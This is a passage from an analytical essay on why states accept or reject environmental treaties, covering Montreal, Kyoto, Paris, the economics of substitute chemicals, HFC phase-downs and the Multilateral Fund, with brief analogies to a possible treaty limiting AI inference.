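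The value assigned to a statistical life is open to wide disagreement. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* cites 2003 official guidance that gave a range of $1 million to $10 million in academic studies. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988) mentions a nuclear-safety standard that implied a value between $4 million and $100 million, depending on the assumptions.

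The discount rate can matter even more. Analysts count a future harm for less than a present one, reducing it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A harm of *B* dollars in *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the discount rate. For a harm of $1 million, this gives:

| Discount rate | Harm in 50 years | Harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $372,000 | $138,000 |
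| 5% | $87,000 | $7,600 |
| 7% | $34,000 | $1,150 |

*Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* (2007) quotes a more extreme case in which, at a 5 per cent discount rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today.

Montreal's estimated benefits exceed its costs at almost any reasonable discount rate. Even if the EPA had used a rate of 2 per cent and every benefit lay a century ahead, switching to 5 per cent would divide the benefits by 18, leaving about $200 billion, still more than nine times the cost.

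Kyoto is much more sensitive to the discount rate. If its $96 billion benefit to the world also lay a century ahead and was calculated at 5 per cent, a 2 per cent rate would raise it to about $1,700 billion. Costs would rise too, but by less, because they begin sooner. The US benefit would rise from $12 billion to about $220 billion, below the $325 billion cost but well above the $91 billion cost with worldwide emissions trading. The claim that Kyoto was a bad deal therefore depended on how much weight analysts gave to people not yet born.

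According to DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003), Reagan's officials recognised that they faced the same ethical choice over ozone, and they decided to give future generations the same weight as their own. Any reasonable comparison then overwhelmingly favoured regulation. Sunstein observes, though, that those future generations were American.

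Restricting the calculation to one country is also harder than it looks. Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count and How Much* (2022) notes that a consistent American estimate would exclude regulatory costs that fall on foreign investors and customers, and include climate damage abroad that hurts Americans who invest, live or trade there. Its author knows of no good model that does this.

### The Senate, Canada and the exits from Paris

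The Senate's votes match the estimates closely. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for aggressive action on ozone, and the following March it approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously.

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution asking President Clinton not to accept a climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries from its limits. The United States signed it in 1998, but Vice President Gore said the administration would not submit it to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by those countries. In 2001 President Bush rejected it, citing the exemption of China and India and the harm to the economy.

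The Senate never voted on Kyoto because neither president submitted the treaty, as Magraw points out in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*. The 95–0 vote that people often mistake for a rejection of Kyoto is still good evidence that the treaty would have failed, since approval requires two-thirds of the senators present.

Canada accepted a Kyoto target of cutting emissions to 6 per cent below 1990 levels, ratified the protocol in 2002, and then let its emissions grow. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. His main reasons were that Kyoto did not bind the two largest emitters, the United States and China, and that Canada could by then meet its target only by drastic measures, such as taking every vehicle off the road, or by spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign credits, roughly 1,600 per family.

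This fits Sunstein's account fairly well, because the remaining cost was high and Canada's cuts would have made little difference to its climate. But Canada had made the cost much higher by delaying. The governing Conservatives had also disliked Kyoto from the start, and much of their support came from Alberta, where the oil industry was expanding.

The American exits from Paris are harder to explain by national costs, because countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. A government that thought its target too expensive could have weakened it instead of leaving. When President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, he relied on a consultants' study for business groups that forecast up to 2.7 million lost jobs by 2025. He also claimed that the whole agreement would reduce warming by only 0.2 °C.

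When President Trump ordered the second withdrawal in January 2025, he objected to sending taxpayers' money to countries that he said did not need or deserve it, though the Paris Agreement let each government set the size of its own contribution. Clean energy had become cheaper since the first withdrawal. Each time the United States joined or left, the main change was the party in the White House.

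The United States is still outside the Paris Agreement in late 2026. It joined both times by presidential decision, without a Senate vote, so a future president could file the papers to rejoin the same way, and membership would resume 30 days later.

### Predicting which states will push and which will resist

If perceived costs and benefits drive states' positions, researchers should be able to predict those positions by measuring both. The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta tried this in 1994, sorting countries by their vulnerability to environmental damage and their abatement cost, the expense of cutting the pollution.

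| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expected pushers to demand strict rules and draggers to resist them, with the other two groups in between. In *National Self-interest* (2002), they report that the predictions for ozone were largely right. They also found that governments accepted stricter rules as abatement became cheaper, and that countries hoping to sell pollution-control technology favoured stricter rules.

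However, the scheme was wrong about important countries in the ozone case. It classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, but both ended up supporting large cuts. A theory built on the same idea as Sunstein's therefore partly fails on his best example. One reason may be that the scheme rates each country's costs only as high or low relative to other countries' costs. America's cost could be high by that standard and still be tiny compared with its benefit.

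The scheme was less successful at explaining the acid rain negotiations. When European countries negotiated a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions in the 1980s, it explained the behaviour of the pushers well, but the other three groups mostly stayed passive.

For climate change, Ian Rowlands applied the same approach to 24 countries and predicted whether each would promote an agreement, resist one or stay passive. Eleven behaved as predicted, which is only modestly better than the eight or so expected from random guessing. Yasuko Kawashima's interviews in five industrialised countries suggest that the measurements miss the influence of political leaders. American officials stressed the cost of cutting emissions, as the theory would predict, but in Germany, Japan and the Netherlands political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the cost or the scientific evidence of harm.

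Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that the scheme is meant only to give a first estimate of where states will stand. It seems useful for that, as long as nobody relies on it to predict the position of a particular country whose vote could decide the outcome.

### Did the estimates drive the decisions?

Cost estimates can closely match decisions without having caused them. Officials may have acted for other reasons, or commissioned the estimates to support what they already wanted to do.

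The best evidence that expected costs played a causal role in the Montreal Protocol is a memorandum written while Reagan's officials were still debating their position. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987), written for the president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20 per cent would prevent about 993,000 American deaths from skin cancer. It valued this benefit at $1,328 billion after discounting, or about $1.3 million per death, and put the cost at no more than $13 billion. A further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 79,000 deaths, valued at $106 billion, so most of the benefit came from the early steps.

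The EPA did not finish its full analysis until August 1988, five months after the Senate approved the treaty, so Moore's figures are better evidence of what officials believed when they chose their position.

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann doubts that such analysis mattered much. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), he argues that a coalition of scientists and officials at the EPA, the State Department and other agencies won the treaty despite resistance from the White House, with help from American manufacturers who wanted their European competitors to face similar rules. For this history, Grundmann relies largely on *Ozone Diplomacy*, by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick. Sunstein quotes the same book, in which Benedick calls the Council's study "a major break" in the internal dispute.

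The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The study probably helped the coalition defend the American position against sceptics in the White House, but it did not create that position. The United States had supported international controls since 1983, four years before Moore's memorandum.

Magraw, a government official during most of the Kyoto debate, similarly complains that agencies with different duties and values fought over American climate policy, and that no estimate of costs and benefits won general agreement. Magraw also lists other obstacles, including a Congress hostile to regulation and the second Bush administration's ties to the oil industry. Three people at a ceremony in 2001 remembered President Bush answering that it "wouldn't be cool" when someone asked him why the United States would not join Kyoto.

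Magraw's strongest example is the Law of the Sea Convention. Industry, environmental groups, the security establishment and both presidents supported it, but the Senate did not approve it. High costs cannot explain this, so the Senate at the time might have been reluctant to approve Kyoto even if it had been cheap.

Magraw also argues that the Kyoto estimates should have covered more than the treaty itself, because much of its value lay in the later agreements it might have made possible. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions.

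In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan, then at the Congressional Budget Office, accept that perceived costs and benefits matter but doubt Sunstein's remedy of bringing in developing countries through worldwide permit trading. They point out that China would join only if it received enough permits to cover its expected growth. The United States would then get fewer permits and have to buy some from China, which would make the treaty more attractive to China and even less attractive to the United States.

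They also think the damage estimates understate the main reason to cut emissions, which is to avoid a catastrophe. Nordhaus and Boyer converted a small chance of an enormous loss into a much smaller certain loss, but people who buy fire insurance knowingly pay more than their expected loss. This criticism is compatible with Sunstein's explanation of why the United States refused Kyoto, which depends on what officials believed at the time, but it suggests that their beliefs could change even if the costs did not. The benefit of a limit on AI inference would be similarly hard to value, because much of it would be a lower chance of disasters whose probability nobody can estimate reliably.

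Some evidence also suggests that politics influences the estimates. Legal Planet notes that the first Trump administration used a substantially higher discount rate for climate damage, which made cutting emissions look less worthwhile. Politics could influence the Kyoto figures more than the Montreal ones, because the choice among reasonable assumptions could change whether Kyoto looked worthwhile.

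### Forecast and realised costs

States decide based on forecasts, which may prove wrong. Sunstein reports that the Montreal Protocol cost the United States even less than the EPA had expected, because of technological innovation. Moore had earlier noted that the cost could be much lower if substitutes for CFCs turned out cheaper.

Such a forecast is hard to check because the treaty changed. The EPA's $21 billion was for cutting CFC use by half, but the parties later agreed to end CFC use altogether. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, partly avoids this problem by comparing marginal costs, meaning the cost of avoiding one more kilogram of a chemical. When a limit makes CFCs scarce, their price rises until users find it cheaper to switch than to buy. Market prices therefore indicate the marginal cost, which can be compared with forecasts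 from before and after the Montreal conference.

Opponents of the phase-out expected much higher costs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* forecast $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. The institute campaigns against regulation, and its *Doomsday Déjà vu*, by Lieberman, later maintained that the realised costs were substantial and the danger exaggerated. The costs probably were substantial in absolute terms, since Sunstein's rough worldwide estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, puts them at $235 billion up to 2060, with a net benefit of about $900 billion.

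Cost overestimates are common for environmental and safety rules generally. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecast and actual costs for 25 rules and found that the forecast was too high for 12 and too low for 6. But the cost was often lower than forecast because the rule had reduced pollution less than expected, in which case the benefits were probably lower too.

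*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) argues that frequent overestimates do not prove that forecasters are biased. Suppose that analysts forecast a cost of 10 for each of ten rules, and that nine turn out to cost 8 and one costs 28. The forecasts were too high nine times out of ten, and the ratio of forecast to actual cost averaged 1.16, yet the total cost was 100, as predicted. A government considering a new treaty can reasonably hope that it will cost less than forecast, but it also has to allow for the rare case that costs far more.

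### Total cost and concentrated cost

National totals also don't show who pays. A cost of $1 billion spread over 300 million people is about $3 each, and hardly anyone will lobby against it. If five firms split the same cost, each pays $200 million and has a strong reason to fight it.

Britain's changing position on CFCs is a fairly clean test of how expected costs affect support for a treaty. In the 1980s the British government was among the strongest opponents of strict limits. Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers, had great influence on the government, and CFC exports brought in foreign currency. Finland, Norway and New Zealand, which made no CFCs, supported strict limits.

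By 1990, Britain and the rest of the European Community supported a complete phase-out, even though the proposed limits had become much tighter. If total cost had determined Britain's position, its opposition should have hardened. By then, Imperial Chemical Industries had come to see a profitable market in substitutes. The firm's interests predict the change far better than total cost does, although Grundmann also credits Margaret Thatcher's new enthusiasm for the environment.

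The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had changed sides earlier. In the 1970s one of its executives told senators that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was pure speculation, but in 1986 the company supported an international freeze. CFCs were not especially profitable for DuPont, and it had a good chance of selling the replacements. It also wanted as many countries as possible in the treaty, so that competitors could not move production to countries outside it.

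Evidence from other environmental policies supports the same conclusion. *Environmental Policy, Public Interest and Political Market* examined 22 developed countries and concluded that the influence of pressure groups explained their policies better than the public interest did.

Kyoto is a weaker test because its costs were both large in total and concentrated. Coal and oil producers had the most to lose, but higher energy prices would have affected almost every household and firm. Broad costs better explain the Senate's 95–0 vote, since costs confined to coal and oil states would probably have divided the chamber. Overall, concentrated costs seem to be the better predictor of which countries resist at first and when they stop, but a large total cost makes resistance much harder to overcome.

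The two kinds of cost are also linked, because the firms that expect to lose most have the strongest reason to promote high estimates of the total. The American Prospect describes a 1990s dispute over American air-quality rules, which the EPA expected to cost $6 billion to $8 billion. A staff member at the Council of Economic Advisers estimated $60 billion, and industry opponents quickly adopted that figure.

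## Substitutes for what the treaty restricts

DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) both came to support a phase-out of CFCs once they expected to make money from the replacements. Whether this could happen again depends on whether the Montreal Protocol led firms to develop those replacements. If it did, states can sign a costly treaty before a substitute is ready. If industry already had the replacements ready before 1987, the protocol's timing was lucky, and states should wait for a substitute before they sign.

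A substitute may already be on sale, or firms may only expect that they could make one if it were profitable. It may also carry its own risk. The hand pumps that replaced CFC propellants in spray bottles were cheap, available and harmless. HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in car air conditioners, had no commercial use when states signed the Montreal Protocol. Like other HFCs, it also warms the climate.

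### Spray cans and refrigerators

The American aerosol ban of 1978 shows that a restriction can be easy when substitutes are already on sale. From 15 October, manufacturers could no longer make CFCs for most spray products, and bans on filling the cans and shipping them between states followed within six months. Many firms had already switched to other gases or mechanical pumps, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Fluorocarbon emissions from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The Consumer Product Safety Commission expected the ban to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion cans sold each year, since most of the rest already used other propellants.

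The ban still had a large effect. Aerosols accounted for more than half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s, and the EPA (1993) calculated that the ban eliminated about 95 per cent of CFC use in aerosols.

The hand pump could replace CFCs in spray cans, but refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foams had no comparable substitute. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to freeze these other uses of CFCs, industry blocked the proposal.

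In a September 1986 position statement, DuPont backed an international limit on CFCs and described what might replace them. By 1980 its researchers had found several compounds that suited some existing uses. One of them, now known as HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production, but wider use would have required new equipment. DuPont thought alternatives could reach the market in volume in roughly five years if it had an incentive to develop them, and complained that neither customers nor regulators had provided one.

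Sunstein attributes American industry's change of position in 1986 to significant progress on safe substitutes. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), which drew on help from DuPont officials, gives a less favorable account of that progress. DuPont had stopped funding research on alternatives in the early 1980s because the candidates were either too toxic or too expensive. In 1986 it expected the replacements to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs. Nobody would pay that while CFCs were still on sale, so the replacements would have a market only if governments created one.

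High prices were less of an obstacle for refrigerator makers. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold price increase would add only $18. These firms worried more about having to scrap equipment early.

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. They still sold CFCs for spray cans, so they stood to lose business that American producers had lost years before. Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that the European Community's position relied largely on the data and arguments of ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst, which wanted to delay the cost of switching as long as possible. During the talks, American negotiators came across an official Community instruction on Atochem's letterhead.

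ICI's investment came later. In March 1988, six months after states signed the protocol, a British minister told Parliament that the company had scheduled a rapid increase in spending on alternatives (Hansard 1988). DuPont's best candidate, HFC-134a, still faced at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Substitutes for use in spray cans existed well before the treaty, but for cooling, the large producers had promising molecules and could reasonably expect to succeed.

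### Counting patents before and after 1987

The economist Eugénie Dugoua tested whether the protocol caused the research that followed. If firms had largely solved the problem before 1987, most of the patents and scientific articles should date from before then. If the protocol prompted the work, research should rise afterwards, and faster than research on similar chemicals unrelated to ozone.

Dugoua chose 14 molecules that scientists and industry regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Chemists had known of these molecules for decades because they are close relatives of CFCs. CFC-12, for instance, contains two atoms of chlorine, the element that destroys ozone. Replacing one chlorine atom with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Firms still had to learn how toxic the molecules were, how to make them cheaply in bulk and how to adapt equipment to them.

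Dugoua searched the text of 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for every known name of 14 molecules. At least one of the molecules appeared in 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

A rise after 1987 might only reflect a growing chemical industry, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants. These are industrial chemicals, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that American law lists because they are toxic. From 171 of them, Dugoua selected the 28 whose trends before 1987 came closest to those of the substitutes. The estimated effect of the treaty is

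(substitutes after − substitutes before) − (pollutants after − pollutants before),

adjusted for differences in the subjects that the documents discuss. For patents this comes to about 21 extra a year for each molecule, compared with an average of 5.4 before the treaty, a rise of nearly 400 per cent. For articles it is 12.6 extra a year on an average of 2.19. That works out at 576 per cent, although the paper's introduction gives 500.

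This method counts a patent three times if it mentions three of the substitutes, and more than a third of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua therefore also combined the 14 molecules into a single unit and compared it with a synthetic control, a weighted average of pollutants that matched the substitutes' record up to 1985. This comparison gave much smaller estimates.

| Method | Extra patents per year | Rise in patents | Extra articles per year | Rise in articles |
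|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, no comparison group | 30 per molecule | 551% | 13 per molecule | 594% |
| Comparison with 28 pollutants | 21 per molecule | nearly 400% | 13 per molecule | 576% |
| Synthetic control | 84 for all 14 together | 135% | 49 for all 14 together | 177% |

The synthetic control estimate is probably the most reliable of the three because it counts each document once, and it also shows research more than doubling. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted Dugoua's article three days after that version's date and published it in 2025 with the same conclusions, so the results are unlikely to have changed much.

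The comparison rules out general growth in chemistry, but not other events that affected CFCs alone. In March 1988 scientists established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, and public alarm could have driven the research on substitutes. Dugoua checked this with six substitutes used only in applications that consumers never see, such as industrial chillers. Patents rose sharply for almost all of these too, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation.

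The threat of national laws is harder to rule out. Maxwell and Briscoe report that by 1986 DuPont's environmental manager and the head of the industry's lobby group both thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted, so some of the research might have happened without a treaty. Dugoua's estimate also combines the effect of the 1987 signature with the effects of the protocol's 1990 and 1992 amendments and the national laws that carried them out.

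### Had firms hidden the substitutes?

Dugoua could test the European suspicion of a secret breakthrough by looking at when patents were filed. A firm that had already invented a substitute would have had little reason to patent it while CFCs were unregulated. Once states signed the protocol in September 1987, the firm would have hurried to file before a competitor did, so patents should have jumped within a few months and then fallen back.

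The monthly patent counts rose gradually over more than two years, and they rose in a similar way for companies with earlier patents on the substitutes and companies with none. Of the 566 firms that patented after 1987, 87 per cent were newcomers, and they produced 43 per cent of the patents. It would also have been difficult to keep the work secret, because producers had to test the chemicals in their customers' equipment and several producers were working on the same molecules.

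Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and its rival Allied filed patents that later inventors cited heavily. They probably had a head start on a few technologies, which can matter a great deal. But most of their patents date from 1989 or later, so the large hidden stock that Europeans feared seems not to have existed.

Patents on 14 molecules also leave out much of what replaced CFCs. Electronics firms had cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, and DuPont planned to sell them a new solvent. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the firms switched to water-based cleaning, or to manufacturing processes that needed no cleaning, before DuPont had the replacement to offer. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business to substitutes it didn't make.

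### How a modest first target lowered the cost of later ones

The Montreal Protocol's first target was a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998. Industry could achieve much of that by recycling CFCs, using them more carefully and switching to substitutes in the easier applications. Only a complete phase-out would require new molecules for refrigeration and air conditioning. Industry lobbied successfully against a phase-out in 1987, but states agreed to one in 1990 and brought the deadline forward in 1992.

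Dugoua argues that the first target made the later ones affordable. In Barrett's example of a hundred states, the cost of a cut is fixed at 10. Suppose instead that each state can make an easy cut for 3 and then a hard one for 10, and that each cut benefits every state by 4. As before, states make the easy cut even without a treaty, while a treaty requiring the hard cut attracts only three members. But if firms learn enough from the easy cut to bring the cost of the hard one below 4, all 100 states will make the hard cut too.

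Research might bring the cost down only to 6. That would not be enough by itself, because a state that joins would still lose a net 2. But this net loss would be down from 6, so trade penalties would work with fewer members. If each member imposes a penalty of 0.1 on outsiders, the tipping point falls from 60 members to 20.

None of this happens unless firms believe the first target will be enforced. A firm will not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a more expensive chemical if its competitors can keep selling the cheap one. Dugoua credits the trade restrictions with convincing firms that the limits would bind everyone. A modest target without enforcement, as in the Paris Agreement, gives firms much less reason to invest.

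### Methyl bromide and the strawberry growers

Methyl bromide was harder to replace. Farmers injected the gas into soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops, and it killed worms, fungi and weed seeds in one treatment. No single alternative did all of that everywhere. The protocol required developed countries to end most uses by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, but a party could ask for a critical-use exemption. It had to show that losing the chemical would seriously disrupt a market and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative.

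For 2005, the year the ban was due to begin, the United States obtained exemptions for about 9,500 tonnes, or 37 per cent of its 1991 use. This allowance was larger than the 30 per cent limit of the previous two years, although part of the supply had to come from existing stocks.

Growers had other options, including other fumigants, steam and growing plants without soil. These cost more or worked less reliably, and California restricted the most useful of the other fumigants because it posed health risks. Methyl iodide looked like the closest replacement and did little harm to ozone, but scientists and farmworkers strongly opposed it because it was toxic. Its manufacturer withdrew it from the American market in 2012.

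The exemptions for methyl bromide shrank anyway. The last one for American strawberry fields covered 2016, and by the early 2020s exemptions worldwide had fallen to a few dozen tonnes a year. Growers had to justify their requests every year, and they gradually learned to combine several weaker substitutes. However, the parties never limited the use of methyl bromide to kill pests in traded goods, which still consumes roughly 10,000 tonnes a year.

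Poor substitutes delayed the phase-out of methyl bromide by about a decade but did not defeat it. Ownership of the substitutes may have mattered as much as their quality. DuPont could hope to profit from selling replacements for CFCs, while strawberry growers could only lose when methyl bromide was phased out.

### HFCs and the second round of replacement

The chemicals that replaced CFCs solved the ozone problem only in stages, and they created a climate problem. The table shows each chemical's ozone damage relative to CFC-11, and its warming per kilogram over a century relative to carbon dioxide.

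| Refrigerant | Ozone damage | Warming | Remaining drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | Damages ozone and climate |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | Still damages both, though less |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | Strong greenhouse gas |
| HFC-32 | 0 | 675 | Weaker greenhouse gas, slightly flammable |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | Below 5 | Breaks down into a very long-lasting acid |
| Propane | 0 | Below 5 | Highly flammable |

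DuPont once planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, which also deplete ozone, though less than CFCs do. It told Congress in 1990 that HCFCs were indispensable, but Congress limited them that year. A cap on AI inference could similarly push developers towards models that need less computation but are just as dangerous.

By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. This time many of the replacements clearly came before the treaty, the Kigali Amendment. Cooling Post, a trade news service, reports that a significant number of patents on HFC substitutes date from the 2000s, citing a DuPont process for making HFO-1234yf that goes back to 2005. The amendment cannot have caused that work, but regulation still played a part, because the European Union was already preparing to ban HFC-134a from the air conditioners of new car models.

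The amendment also makes room for uses that have no substitute. It does not require a complete phase-out, and it counts HFCs by their warming effect. R-410A, a common HFC blend, has a warming value of about 2,088. A manufacturer that replaces it with the same weight of HFC-32 cuts its counted HFC use by two-thirds.

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Almost all parties have met their first targets. The Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, compared with a forecast in which emissions nearly triple.

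Those first targets were fairly easy for developing countries. Most only had to freeze their use at a level based on their 2020 to 2022 average, plus an allowance for the HCFCs they were giving up. That baseline also gave their producers a reason to keep output high until the end of 2022, so part of the later fall may only reflect the end of that incentive. The deeper cuts will be a better test. Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, argue that making those cuts faster would cost less than keeping to the agreed schedule.

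Some uses still lack good replacements. The Secretariat names fire suppression in aircraft and propellants in asthma inhalers, where any new gas must pass strict safety tests. American regulators exempted some inhalers from the aerosol ban in 1978 because they had no alternative, and inhalers are still on the list almost 50 years later. Demand for air conditioning is also growing so quickly that the Secretariat doubts new refrigerants alone will be enough. It also wants buildings that need less cooling.

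Making the replacements also releases ozone-depleting chemicals. The protocol does not restrict these chemicals when factories use them up as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that very little would escape. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* describes a study estimating that 3.6 per cent of production escapes, seven times the earlier figure. Without further action, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by 6 to 11 years.

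### Solar, wind and batteries

Clean energy has become far cheaper than most people expected when states negotiated Kyoto. Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity fell by about 90 per cent for new solar plants and about 70 per cent for onshore wind. Battery prices also fell by about 90 per cent.

The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 per cent with each doubling of the world's cumulative production. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by about 89 per cent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). This resembles Dugoua's account of ozone, in which doing the easy part first makes the rest cheaper.

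Treaties deserve only part of the credit for cheaper renewable power. Germany began requiring utilities to buy renewable power in 1991, before any climate treaty existed, and Japan started subsidising rooftop solar in 1994. But Germany raised its payments sharply in 2000, when it had a Kyoto target to meet, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply the European market that such subsidies created. Kyoto's credits also helped pay for wind farms in China and India, though some of these would probably have been built anyway. By the time states adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, solar power already cost less than half what it had in 2010. Cheaper technology seems to be more a reason the agreement was possible than a result of it, although the agreement may have encouraged investment since.

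Cheap substitutes have also done less for the climate than they did for ozone. The Montreal Protocol forced CFCs off the market, but no climate treaty does the same to coal. New solar plants can meet additional demand while coal plants keep running, and global emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025. Solar panels also don't quite replace a coal plant, because a grid needs batteries or other backup after dark.

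Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the CFC business, and they expected to sell the replacements. Coal producers, by contrast, mostly do not make solar panels, so cheap solar leads them to oppose a treaty rather than support it.

Several industries are about as far from having substitutes as refrigeration was in 1987, or further. Cement works release carbon dioxide from limestone, whatever fuel heats it. Batteries are too heavy for long flights, and low-carbon fuel costs several times as much as kerosene. Steelmakers can use hydrogen instead of coal, but usually at a higher price. Substitutes are expected in these industries but are not yet available, and no binding limit has made it safe for firms to invest in them.

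### Could armies replace chemical weapons?

A common explanation for the success of the Chemical Weapons Convention is that the great powers no longer needed chemical weapons. Gas drifts with the wind, troops with masks and suits can survive it, and by the 1980s accurate conventional weapons could destroy most of the same targets. Nuclear weapons provided a stronger deterrent. The timing supports this view. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop production, three years before the convention opened for signature.

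But chemical weapons were still useful. In the 1980s they helped Iraq win battles against Iranian troops, many of whom had poor protection. Governments also had reasons to give them up that were unrelated to substitutes, including public disgust and the fear that more states would acquire them. Substitutes probably let the strongest armies give up chemical weapons with little loss, without being the whole reason for the decision.

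Weaker states may have no replacement. A government without nuclear weapons or a modern air force cannot easily find another deterrent against a neighbour that has both. Egypt has long linked its refusal to join the convention to Israel's nuclear arsenal. A weapon that is obsolete for one state could therefore be irreplaceable for another, and the convention's single rule for all members does not change that.

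## Payments from some states to others

A state that has no cheap substitute may still accept a limit if other states offer it a side payment, which can be money, technology or some other benefit. Payments helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol, and a trade concession probably helped bring Russia into the Kyoto Protocol. But Kyoto's emission credits also gave some chemical factories a reason to make more of a powerful greenhouse gas.

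### When a payment can work

In Barrett's hundred-state example, a state loses a net 6 by cutting its emissions, so it will not act unless another state pays it at least 6. An identical state would not pay that much, because it gains only 4 from the other's cut. A state that gained 12 would, and any payment between 6 and 12 would leave both better off.

Two ordinary states could also share the payment, since together they gain 8. But each would prefer the other to pay, so free-riding reappears among the payers. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports Barrett's view that payments promote cooperation only when countries' positions differ enough, and probably only alongside a threat such as trade sanctions.

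Paying in yearly instalments, and stopping if the recipient misses a target, limits what either side can lose. A payer that hands over everything in advance has no leverage if the recipient keeps the money and continues emitting, while a recipient that cuts emissions first has to trust the payer not to lose interest.

The hardest problem is deciding what to pay for. Payers usually reward a state for emitting less than it would have without the payment, which gives the state a reason to exaggerate what it would have emitted, or even to raise it. Suppose a factory receives $5 for each unit of waste gas it destroys, and destroying a unit costs $1. If making an extra unit costs $2, the factory earns $2 by making the gas and then destroying it. A treaty that paid firms to switch off AI data centres could similarly encourage them to build more.

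### How Montreal's fund pays

The original Montreal Protocol promised developing countries help only in general terms. In June 1990 the parties met in London and created what became the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed incremental costs of meeting the protocol's limits. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* requires this money to be additional to other aid.

Richer countries pay into the fund according to the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget, with no country paying more than 22 per cent. For 2024 to 2026, the United States' share was $38.5 million a year, Japan's $23.8 million and Germany's $18.1 million, according to InforMEA's *Decision XXXV/1*. Seven donors and seven of the 144 developing countries eligible for funding sit on the executive committee that controls the spending, so neither group can control the fund alone.

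The fund covers more than new factories. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes converting plants or closing them early, buying patents, retraining workers and, for a limited period, using more expensive materials. The committee must choose the most cost-effective option, avoid counting anything twice and take savings into account.

Suppose a refrigerator maker that uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year wants to switch:

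| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $1,000,000 |
| Patents and retraining | $200,000 |
| More expensive materials during the transition | $300,000 |
| Savings from more efficient production | −$200,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,300,000 |
| Deduction because foreign investors own 20 per cent of the firm | −$260,000 |
| Eligible cost | $1,040,000 |

That comes to $10.40 for each kilogram of yearly CFC use. The committee also sets cost-effectiveness thresholds for different industries. If the threshold here were $10 per kilogram, the firm would get $1 million and have to pay the rest itself.

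These rules cause disputes. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* describes an Indian project that the fund refused because it would have created new capacity instead of replacing an existing plant. The refusal frustrated India, but a fund that paid for new capacity would have struggled to separate incremental costs from ordinary industrial investment.

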